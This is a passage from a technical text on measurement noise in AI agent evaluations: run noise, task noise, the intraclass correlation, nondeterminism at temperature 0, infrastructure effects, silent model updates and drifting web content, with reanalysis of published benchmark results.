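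There is some evidence of the same shift between run noise and task noise in real models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, at two temperatures. Run noise was larger than task noise at 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed similar.

The argument is less exact for agents. An agent makes many choices in a row, and choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't necessarily produce the most likely final result. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee identical attempts in practice. For a team that cares only about a fixed set of tasks and will use the agent at the lower temperature anyway, reducing run noise is useful. Miller makes an exception for evaluations whose purpose is to study the model at the new temperature. Anyone who wants to generalise to other tasks should keep the normal temperature and run more attempts.

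### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses the split as a single number. For attempts grouped by task, it is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = task variance / (task variance + run variance).

The ICC is also the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same randomly drawn task. The three agents in the table have ICCs of 1, 0 and 1/3. Since the total error is known from the score, the ICC is enough to split it into its two parts. The run noise is the single-run standard error multiplied by √(1 − ICC), and the task noise is the same standard error multiplied by √ICC. With an ICC of 0.75, for example, the run noise is half the single-run standard error.

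Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the ICC with 64 attempts per question, an unusually large number. They used all 165 GAIA validation questions, which require steps such as web searches and calculations, and 50 of the 824 FRAMES questions, which require facts from several documents. A language model graded the answers, and an attempt that took longer than two minutes counted as a fail.

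Their GAIA results for two models with web search are below. The last two columns follow from the variances and ICCs that they published.

| GAIA level | Model | Success rate | ICC | Run variance | Run noise in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 | 3.8 points |
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 | 3.2 points |
| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 | 2.7 points |
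| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 | 2.7 points |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 | 4.1 points |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 | 6.0 points |

On FRAMES, the ICC ranged from 0.496 for GPT-5 with search to 0.735 for GPT-4o with search, across eight model set-ups.

Mustahsan and colleagues also report that the ICC falls as attempts accumulate and settles after 8 to 32, and they suggest using this to decide how many attempts to run. Much of the fall probably comes from bias in their estimate. They calculate the task variance as the plain variance of the pass shares, without subtracting (run variance)/K. For GPT-5 on Level 3, this omission should give an ICC of about 0.69 with two attempts, 0.66 with four and 0.64 with eight. They report 0.686, 0.658 and 0.636. A corrected estimate would still be imprecise with two attempts, but it wouldn't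 drift downwards in this way. The bias is negligible with 64 attempts, so the table is unaffected.

### Does a high ICC mean a reliable agent?

On Level 3, GPT-5's run variance was more than double GPT-4o's. Two attempts at the same question would disagree about 19% of the time for GPT-5 and about 9% of the time for GPT-4o, so a team repeating the test would see GPT-5's score vary more. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPT-5 dramatically improved both accuracy and consistency over GPT-4o, because they read the ICC as a measure of how consistently an agent behaves, and the ICC doubled too.

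GPT-4o's results are stable mostly because it almost always fails. Its ICC is low because the questions barely differ for it, which leaves little task variance to set against the run variance. The measure of outcome consistency from Rabanser and colleagues, described earlier, uses only the variation within tasks. It equals 1 minus four times the run variance, so it puts GPT-4o at 0.83 and GPT-5 at 0.62, the opposite order from the ICC. (Their version leaves out the K/(K − 1) correction. With five attempts per task, an agent with a 50% chance on everything would get 0.2 on average instead of 0.)

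The claim that GPT-5 is more reliable still has some support. The published figures imply that when GPT-4o passes a Level 3 question, it would pass the same question again only about 35% of the time, compared with about 80% for GPT-5. Someone who has seen an agent succeed once and plans to depend on it would care more about this chance of a repeat pass than about how often two attempts agree on failure. But it is a different quantity from the ICC, and reporting it directly would be clearer.

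More fundamentally, the ICC depends on the mix of tasks. If an agent has a 10% chance of passing each hard task and a 90% chance of passing each easy one, the variance of a single attempt is 0.09 on either kind. On a benchmark of 100 hard tasks, its ICC is 0. If easy tasks replace half of them, the variance between tasks becomes 0.16 and the ICC rises to 0.64, although the agent is just as unpredictable on each task.

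Psychologists have long dealt with the same confusion. *Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) distinguishes absolute reliability, the amount of noise in a measurement, from relative reliability, which compares that noise with the differences between people. A test can have lower relative reliability among university students than in the general population simply because students are more alike. In agent benchmarks, tasks take the place of people. Milletarì and Kundu point out that changing either the agent or the task mix can alter how success probabilities are distributed.

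The effect appears in measurements by Mustahsan and colleagues. GPT-4o with search has an ICC of 0.304 on GAIA's Level 3, 0.671 on a random sample of 50 GAIA questions and 0.735 on FRAMES. GPT-5 has a higher ICC than GPT-4o on every GAIA level and a lower one on FRAMES. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which uses an ICC to compare agent configurations, subtracts each task's average score before pooling the tasks to avoid a related distortion. Otherwise, differences between tasks would push the pooled ICC above the value for any single task.

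Mustahsan and colleagues call an ICC below 0.5 poor and one of at least 0.75 good, following *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016). Koo and Li wrote the guideline for clinical measurements and warn that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. A low ICC can also result from too little variety among the subjects, so they recommend using at least 30 varied subjects. GAIA's Level 3 has 26 questions, nearly all of which were too hard for GPT-4o.

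Their advice to use the ICC as a tiebreaker between agents with similar accuracy is sound if both agents attempted the same tasks. Equal success rates mean equal total variance, so the agent with the higher ICC must have the lower run variance. But an accuracy improvement can be trustworthy even if the ICC doesn't improve, contrary to their further claim. On FRAMES, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o with search by 14 points but had a lower ICC. With 64 independent attempts at each of 50 questions, run noise contributes only about 0.7 points to the standard error of that difference, so GPT-5 was better on those questions. Whether it would also be better on other questions depends on the task noise in the difference between the two agents.

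The ICC is the right measure for telling tasks apart. *Assessing reliability in neuroimaging research through intra-class effect decomposition (ICED)* defends it on similar grounds for diagnostic instruments, but accepts that it may reveal nothing about how much repeated measurements differ in their actual units. A developer who wants to find an agent's weak spots from one run needs a high ICC, because otherwise many of the failed tasks will pass next time. Estimating how far the score will move on a repeat run requires the run variance. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend publishing both the ICC and the run variance alongside the accuracy.

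## How random decoding changes an agent's result

Run noise often starts with decoding, the step that turns a language model's probabilities into text. For each token, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The software then adds that token to the context, the text the model reads before it produces the next token, so a different draw changes the probabilities of every later token.

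In a chatbot's answer, sampling a different token may only change the wording. But an agent's text includes commands. If a different token leads to a different command, the harness returns a different output. That output also enters the context, and the agent's next action depends on it.

### Two attempts at one Django task

Bjarnason and colleagues trace this process in the Django task that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, failed in one attempt and passed in another. The task is to make `Paginator`, a class that splits a long list into pages, produce its pages one by one in a loop. The model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning in both attempts, then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other.

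In the first attempt, the agent searched a single file whose path it had guessed. It later inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the attempt failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and passed.

The example shows where the two attempts began to differ, but it doesn't prove that the wording caused the failure. The first search found the right file, and many later tokens differed too.

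Half of the pairs of attempts by DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, had separated by the fifth token after the prompt. In general, the median pair separated within the first 1% of an attempt, but most of these differences don't change the result. The spread of scores in the same experiment implies that if an agent attempted a task twice, one attempt would pass and the other fail about 12% of the time for the steadier of two typical agents and about 22% of the time for the less steady one.

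### Why temperature 0 doesn't make an agent repeatable

The two Django attempts above differed even though both were run at temperature 0, which removes the random draw. Many evaluators expect this setting to make results repeatable. For instance, *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on spotting danger in agents' actions, with temperature 0 and one sample per case "to ensure reproducibility".

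The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model does an enormous number of additions for every token. The rounding errors are usually too small to matter, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

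*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two answers that a model gave to the same question. The text was identical up to a point where, in one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model therefore chose different words, and the answers diverged.

The order of the additions changes because servers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using the server. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains that the low-level GPU programs, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. An identical batch would produce identical output, but a user has no control over the other requests in the batch.

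Yuan and colleagues also attribute the variation to the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel parts do their work. Thinking Machines Lab considers that explanation incomplete, because a GPU gives identical results when it repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times. The disagreement doesn't affect the measurements, since both teams found that outputs change with the batch size.

Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

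Rounding can also change scores. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the twelve combinations. The standard error of a single run on 30 problems is at most 9.1 points, so rounding alone moved this model's score about as much as independent random attempts could. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.0 point.

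*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that agent runs were not comparable even at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. Two runs of an identical agent based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 56.0 and 54.8.

### What repeatable decoding costs

One fix is to reduce the rounding errors by computing in the 32-bit number format FP32 instead of BF16, the 16-bit format models usually use. When Yuan and colleagues tried this, the share of one model's MATH500 answers that differed somewhere across the twelve set-ups fell from over 90% to 2.2%. But FP32 takes twice the memory and time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It is nearly as repeatable as FP32 and uses 34% less memory.

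The other fix is to use kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally takes 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version for SGLang, a program for running open-weight models, with an average slowdown of 34%. This version can also repeat random draws above temperature 0 by using a seed supplied with each request. At its release it did not support mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large models, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging.

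Both fixes require control of the server, which people using a hosted model don't have. They can't choose the number format, kernels or hardware, and some can't even set the temperature. The client used for *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate, had no temperature or seed setting, and about two thirds of repeated identical calls returned a different score. Even if a provider accepts a seed, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) notes that the seed has no random draw to control at temperature 0, and that providers don't guarantee identical outputs anyway. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) adds that the provider can change the model's build, load and routing at any time, so no team using a hosted model can hold them constant.

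Even perfect repeatability would not make a score more precise, because every run would produce the same lucky and unlucky results, and a small change to the agent could replace them with others. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, prompt edits unrelated to the tasks flipped the results of closely related tasks in opposite directions. Repeatable decoding helps evaluators find bugs and lets others check a result, but estimating success probabilities still requires several attempts with different seeds. Yuan and colleagues likewise recommend random sampling with several runs and error bars for evaluators with enough resources, and FP32 for those who can only do a single run at temperature 0.

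### Ten runs each of twelve agents

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much all this moves a benchmark score. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Mistral's coding model Devstral-2. They ran the first two on their own GPUs and the third through Mistral's hosted service. Each model worked in two harnesses. One was nano-agent, a minimal program they wrote themselves, so no model could have trained with it. The other was R2E-Gym, which has more features and was used to train DeepSWE-preview.

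Each model also ran at two temperatures, 0 and the one its developers recommended (0.6, 1.0 and 0.2 respectively). Each of the twelve combinations ran ten times on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts and 1.88 million tool calls.

The table gives the mean score, the standard deviation (SD) of the ten scores and, for comparison, the single-run standard error (SE) calculated from the mean. The SDs and SEs are in percentage points.

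| Model and harness | Mean, recommended temperature | SD | SE | Mean, temperature 0 | SD | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 | 1.7 | 16.4% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 19.2% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 63.8% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
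| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 35.4% | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points. People quote these figures from the paper, but two runs picked at random would typically differ by only 1.0 to 2.5 points, depending on the agent. The best and worst of ten scores are typically about three standard deviations apart, and the gap would grow with more runs.

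In all twelve cases, the spread in scores between runs is smaller than the single-run standard error, as expected if attempts are independent. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym scored 34.4%, with a standard error of 2.1 points and a spread of 1.5 points. Subtracting the square of the spread from the square of the standard error and taking the square root gives about 1.5 points of task noise, so task noise and run noise contributed about equally. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the standard error was 2.2 points and the spread was 1.1, so run noise made up about a quarter of the variance.

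The single-run standard error already includes run noise, so adding the measured spread to it would count that noise twice. Bjarnason and colleagues rightly warn that an improvement of 2 or 3 points between single runs may be noise, which a reader could already tell from the standard error of 2.1 points, calculated from one score and the number of tasks. The ten runs also show how much of the error an evaluator could remove by repeating runs, and the paper uses this to calculate how many runs are needed.

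Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread, as evaluators hope it will. The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 in four of the six pairs and the same in the other two. That doesn't show that temperature 0 makes agents less stable, since a standard deviation from ten runs is off by about a quarter on average. Taken together, the six variances are 46% higher at temperature 0, but chance could easily produce that difference. Rounding differences are apparently enough to make runs diverge even at temperature 0. In nano-agent, temperature 0 delayed the median token at which runs diverged only from 5 to 56 for DeepSWE-preview, and from 9 to 32 for Qwen3-32B.

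Temperature 0 lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other, but hardly changed Devstral-2's scores. An evaluator who chose temperature 0 to get a more reliable score for DeepSWE-preview would have measured a much worse agent, and the score would have been just as noisy.

The repeated attempts also show that these agents fall between perfect predictability and pure luck. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% on all five (pass^5). If it always passed the same tasks, all three figures would be 34.4%. If it had a 34.4% chance of passing on each attempt at any task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was steadier, with 63.5% on an average attempt, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

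The experiment has two limits. The runs repeated everything, including the tools, so the spread isn't purely a result of decoding. Neither harness shortened the context, whereas many commercial agents summarise their earlier work when the context fills up, which could add more variation.

### A few unstable tasks

Run noise is spread very unevenly over tasks. In the coding benchmark *AgentLens*, 16 of 32 test points gave mixed results over five runs: three passed once, five passed twice, four passed three times and four passed four times. All the run noise comes from these 16 test points. Based on their counts, run noise alone gives a single run's pass rate a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, compared with a total of 7.9.

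The benchmark's builders nevertheless describe their small test set as stable, because its overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points over the five runs. The index may well be stable even though the pass rate isn't, because it averages the pass rate with five scores from a language model that reviews each attempt. Those scores varied less than the pass rate, and averaging six numbers hides most of the variation in any one of them.

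Many individual tasks can also change result while the total stays steady. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, about 32 of 168 tasks changed result between identical runs of a DeepSeek agent, but the total barely moved because the gains and losses cancelled. They won't always cancel. If each of the 32 changes is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the total typically moves by √32 ≈ 5.7 tasks, or 3.4 percentage points. The paper treats differences of less than about five tasks as noise. That threshold looks too low, since identical runs would differ by more than five tasks over a third of the time.

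The harness may affect the variation between runs as much as the model does. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) reports three runs on 65 tasks for each of nine agents. With the model GLM, the standard deviation across runs was 1.0 point in the harness Claude Code and 5.9 points in OpenCode. With only three runs, the 95% interval for each standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to six times that value, so the two intervals overlap. The share of tasks that scored zero in one run and more than zero in another is better evidence of a difference, because it draws on all 65 tasks. It was 32% in Claude Code and 49% in OpenCode.

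### Leading models in late 2026

Newer models are stronger than those that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, but they are not consistent. In October 2026, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues gave seven models five attempts at each of 100 coding tasks (*ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 2026). Engineers wrote the tasks for the benchmark. The graders award partial credit, but the results become pass or fail if only full credit counts as a pass. The published counts put the run noise within a narrow range.

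| Model | Attempts with full credit | Tasks passed at least once in five | Tasks passed all five times | Run noise in one run | Single-run standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 | 2.8 to 3.4 points | 4.4 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 36 | 15 | 2.0 to 2.5 points | 4.2 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 25 | 1 | 2.2 to 2.5 points | 2.8 points |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have similar pass rates and almost the same single-run standard error, but Opus 5.5 is noticeably less consistent. Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest Opus 5.5 for users who can try several times and check the results, and GPT-6 Astra for users who need a single attempt to be right. They reran attempts that hit a step or token limit, including 27 by Opus 5.5, instead of scoring them, so results in real use may be less consistent than those in the table.

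With partial credit, the scores look much more stable. The 95% intervals for run noise in a five-run average were ±0.4 to ±1.9 points, compared with ±3.3 to ±5.5 points for the choice of tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues conclude that rerunning the agents barely moves the scores. For a single run, however, the run-noise intervals would be √5 times as wide, or about ±0.9 to ±4.2 points.

Fable 5.1 had the most stable total, at ±0.4, even though its scores on individual tasks varied more than any other model's. The paper attributes this to variation averaging out across tasks, but that can only be part of the explanation. Its scores on a single task had an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. Averaging over 100 independent tasks would reduce this to at least 1.7 points for the total, but the five totals had a standard deviation of about 0.5. Totals that close together would occur only about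 1% of the time for a given model, though the chance is higher that at least one of seven models would show them. The small spread was probably luck, and another five runs would show more.

The same caution applies to *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep changing a web application over ten requests. Three runs gave a standard deviation of 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper calls these coarse estimates.

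With only one task, run noise can't be averaged over tasks, and it can be larger than the differences between agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each result on a million flights the agents never saw. They ran each of six pairings of a harness and an open-weight model 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107 on their accuracy measure, while the best and worst pairings' averages were only 0.0095 apart. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Retraining from the same delivered program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so this variation didn't come from scoring.

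### When decoding noise is small

In some evaluations, the choice of tasks affects the score far more than random decoding does. *MemCode* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, reports six runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 on 1,540 questions about long conversations. The scores were around 78% and spanned 0.84 points, which suggests a standard deviation between runs of about 0.3 points. The standard error of a single run is 1.06 points. Unlimited runs would reduce this only to about 1.0, so extra runs would be a waste of money for anyone who wants to generalise to other questions.

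This was a question-answering test, with far fewer steps than a typical coding task. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer attempts to vary more, because an early difference has more steps in which to grow, but they did not test this. The results from Vrdoljak and colleagues loosely fit this idea. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 took the fewest steps, with medians of 33 and 73, and had the steadiest scores on individual tasks. But Gemini 3.8 Flash took the most steps, with a median of 166, and was steadier than Fable 5.1, which had a median of 127. The number of steps is at best a rough guide to how much results vary between runs, so an evaluator who needs to measure that variation has to repeat some attempts.

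## Tools, servers, websites and graders: variation that many tasks share

An agent's result also depends on the machine that runs its commands, the service that hosts its model, the websites it visits and whatever grades its work. Random decoding affects each attempt separately, so its effects largely cancel over hundreds of tasks. But a slow server can shift the results of hundreds of attempts in the same direction, and averaging over those attempts doesn't remove the shift.

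Suppose a command in one attempt briefly needs more memory than its container may use, and the system kills the container. That attempt fails, but the others are unaffected. Accidents like this are one more reason a task's success probability can be below 1, and the single-run standard error already includes their effect.

If the hosted model responds slowly for an afternoon, more attempts run out of time, and the run scores lower than it would have the next morning. Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send per minute, can have the same effect. A harness that runs 100 attempts in parallel may hit the cap, and its agents then spend part of their allotted hour waiting. Both are examples of a shared shift, a change that raises or lowers success on many tasks in one run together, and the single-run standard error does not account for it.

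A faulty test produces the same grading error in every run. This biases the score without adding variation between runs, so repeating the run doesn't reveal the error.

### How a shared shift adds to the variance

Suppose the conditions during a run add s to every task's success probability, so that task i passes with probability p_i + s. The shift s changes from run to run, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of t. (A faster server won't help with a task that the agent can never solve, so in practice s is the shift in the average over tasks.)

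Within one run, s is fixed and the outcomes are independent. The score then varies around its expected value with a variance of about

mean of p_i(1 − p_i) / n,

which is the run noise from before, squared. The expected value itself is the mean of the p_i plus s, and it varies between runs with variance t². Adding the two gives

variance of a run's score = mean of p_i(1 − p_i) / n + t².

(The exact formula also subtracts t²/n, which is negligible.) Only the first term shrinks as the benchmark grows. The table shows the standard deviation of a run's score when the mean of p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.10, a realistic value for coding agents.

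| Tasks (n) | No shared shift | Shared shift with t = 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | 3.4 points | 3.7 points |
| 500 | 1.4 points | 2.1 points |
| 5,000 | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |

The shift adds little to the spread on 89 tasks, because the ordinary noise is much larger. On 5,000 tasks it accounts for nearly all the variation, and adding more tasks would never bring the spread below 1.5 points.

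The single-run standard error also leaves out this shift. An agent that scores 40% on 5,000 tasks has a calculated standard error of 0.7 points, but the shift raises the true standard error to about 1.7. On 500 tasks, the shift raises it only from 2.2 to 2.7. The omission therefore matters most on large benchmarks, where the reported error bars are narrowest.

One run's passes and fails can't reveal the shift. If a slow server lowers an agent's success rate from 40% to 38%, the results look like those of an agent whose success rate is 38% without the slowdown, and the standard error on 500 tasks is 2.2 points either way. Checking the harness's logs for an unusual number of timeouts or slow responses may help.

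Repeating the run helps only if the conditions change between runs. In the 500-task example, four runs on the same afternoon would share one value of s, so their average would still have an error of 1.7 points. Four runs on separate days, each with its own s, would reduce the error to 1.0 points. For this reason, Anthropic recommends running public coding evaluations at several times of day and on several days.

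### Checking repeated runs for a shift

With repeated runs, an evaluator can compare the standard deviation of the run scores with the one that the task-level estimate of the run variance, described earlier, predicts for independent tasks. If the scores vary clearly more than predicted, something probably moved many tasks together, and

t² ≈ (standard deviation of run scores)² − (estimated run variance) / n.

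For example, if ten runs have a standard deviation of 2.1 points and the value predicted from the task-level results is 1.4, the estimate of t is about 1.6 points.

This check needs a lot of runs. Ten runs determine a standard deviation only to within about 24% (1/√(2 × 9)). Even without any shift, the standard deviation of ten scores would be at least 37% larger than predicted one time in twenty, so in the example only a standard deviation above about 1.9 points would be good evidence of a shift. The check would detect a real shift with t = 1.5 just over half the time with ten runs, and about three quarters of the time with twenty.

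The experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues has enough runs to check for a shared shift. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the published pass@5 and pass^5 predict a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5 points between run scores, and the actual figure over ten runs was 1.5. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the prediction is 1.0 to 1.3 points and the actual figure was 1.1. Neither agent's results show any sign of a shared shift, although one with t = 1.5 could have gone unnoticed in both cases. But the extra variation that Buran and Čadek found on Toolathlon is what a shared shift would produce.

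### Memory, processors and time limits

Anthropic tested how computing conditions affect an agent's score by running the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, under six resource settings. It ran the experiment after finding that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of its attempts were failing because of errors in the computing cluster.

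The benchmark recommends how much processing power and memory to give each task. Anthropic's cluster reserved that amount for the container and killed the container as soon as it used more. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the recommendation for a while. Two evaluators could therefore follow the benchmark's specification and still give their agents different tests.

The six settings ranged from strict enforcement of the resource limit to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% without a limit. Up to the threefold level, the success rate didn't change by more than chance could explain. Most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway.

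Beyond that level, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only another 1.6, so the extra resources did more than prevent crashes. They also let the agent use methods that need a lot of memory. On one task about fitting a Bayesian network, some models start by installing a large set of Python data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other models write the mathematics with the standard library and stay within the limit. In total, the success rate was 6 points higher with unlimited resources than under strict enforcement, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

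Anthropic also varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. This is weaker evidence, because if the run variance was about 0.10, run noise alone gives the difference a standard error of about 0.9 points. However, the score did rise with each increase in memory.

A team that always uses the same memory limit won't see this effect in its own repeated runs, because it appears as a shared shift only when someone compares scores from different teams. Anthropic therefore advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched, and notes that infrastructure effects add uncertainty beyond the usual interval. It has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured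 this.

Anthropic suggests that benchmark builders specify two resource levels for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. It recommends choosing them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. But making fewer attempts increases the noise, which makes this test easier to pass. A safer rule would require the confidence interval for the difference to stay within, say, one percentage point of zero.

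Terminal-Bench has since adopted the method. Version 4.0, released in August 2026, recalibrated time, processors and memory by running the tasks with ample headroom and then choosing settings that didn't affect the final scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which, according to Terminal-Bench, leading models rarely or never reach. An exception was Claude Sonnet 5, which sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. Most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model or answers that exceed its output limit, which are due to the agent rather than the server.

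The release also fixed 19 tasks, removed eight, and introduced version numbers that show which old results evaluators can keep. A change in the first number means the tasks or resources have changed, so evaluators must rerun the agents. A change in the second requires only regrading old attempts, and a change in the third requires neither. Snorkel AI already lists a version 4.1, so under this scheme attempts from 4.0 need only regrading.

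*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 77 everyday tasks on the live web, discards attempts interrupted by a timeout or crash and repeats them until one finishes cleanly. This removes infrastructure failures as a source of shifts shared across tasks, but it also gives slow agents extra chances, because an agent can cause a timeout by itself.

### Models that change without notice

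A provider can change a hosted model at any time. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that the endpoint, the address that receives a team's requests, stays the same when this happens, and mentions routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. If the provider changes the model between two runs, the second run tests a different agent under the same name.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect these changes. Each request sends the letter "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Rounding makes these probabilities vary slightly between requests, but a change to the weights or software usually shifts their averages. In tests on models that the researchers had altered, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring costs about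 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices.

They then watched 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because the weights are public. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes, although at the average rate they would have had about six.

That average rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes come at random, the chance of a change between two runs is less than 2% when they are a week apart and about one in three when they are six months apart. A re-test of last spring's agent may therefore use an endpoint that has since changed. However, Chauvin and colleagues measured changes in the model's probabilities, not in its scores, and many of the changes may have had little effect on success rates. None of the providers they contacted confirmed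 what had happened.

There is little evidence that silent updates change benchmark scores. *GardenBench* (2026), a small benchmark that its builders ran every day, recorded a slight fall in GPT-5.6 Sol's score from July 26 to July 27, 2026. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing suggests that the change may have lowered the score, but daily scores also vary when the model stays the same.

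Scores could also vary with the time of day and day of the week if providers save computing power when demand is high. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. They report that daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the average score of each batch of ten answers, and that the best and worst times differed by 14 points.

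The check for a shared shift gives some reason to doubt this. Single answers had a standard deviation of 26 points, so without any rhythm, averages of ten independent answers should have a standard deviation of 8.2 points. The published strengths of the cycles, divided by their stated share of the variance, imply that the averages had a standard deviation of 8.3 points. Chance variation among independent answers would therefore explain nearly all of the spread, which makes cycles of the reported size unlikely. A small rhythm is still possible, but data from one problem can't show whether it would affect many tasks together.

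### Websites and tool servers

Tasks on the live web change over time. Prices move, pages disappear, and a site may start asking visitors to prove that they are human. To measure the effect on scores, Huang and colleagues graded the same set of agent outputs on all 77 tasks three times, using a grader that checks each claim against the current version of the page the agent cited. The average score was 69.0% at first, 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30 days. Because the outputs were identical each time, nearly all of the fall must come from changes on the web.

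A team that graded one agent in early October and another in late October could therefore see a gap of several points between two equally good agents. The gap would come from stale answers rather than harder tasks, because when Huang and colleagues made fresh runs of three agents 30 days apart and graded each run promptly, the scores showed no systematic decline and the agents ranked in the same order. *RMSWeb* (2026), a paper on training web agents, tests all its models within the same time window as a precaution.

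The services that agents call as tools also change over time. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) repeated 246 recorded sequences of tool calls on live servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33% gave the same result as before. Almost all the others still worked but returned something different, and only 0.4% failed because of a changed interface or missing data. Servers for software developers reproduced 90% of their results, while those that search scholarly or government sources reproduced 19% to 25%. A different search result doesn't necessarily change whether the agent succeeds, but a score on the live servers would depend on the date and the topics of the tasks, so the benchmark scores agents against stored responses.

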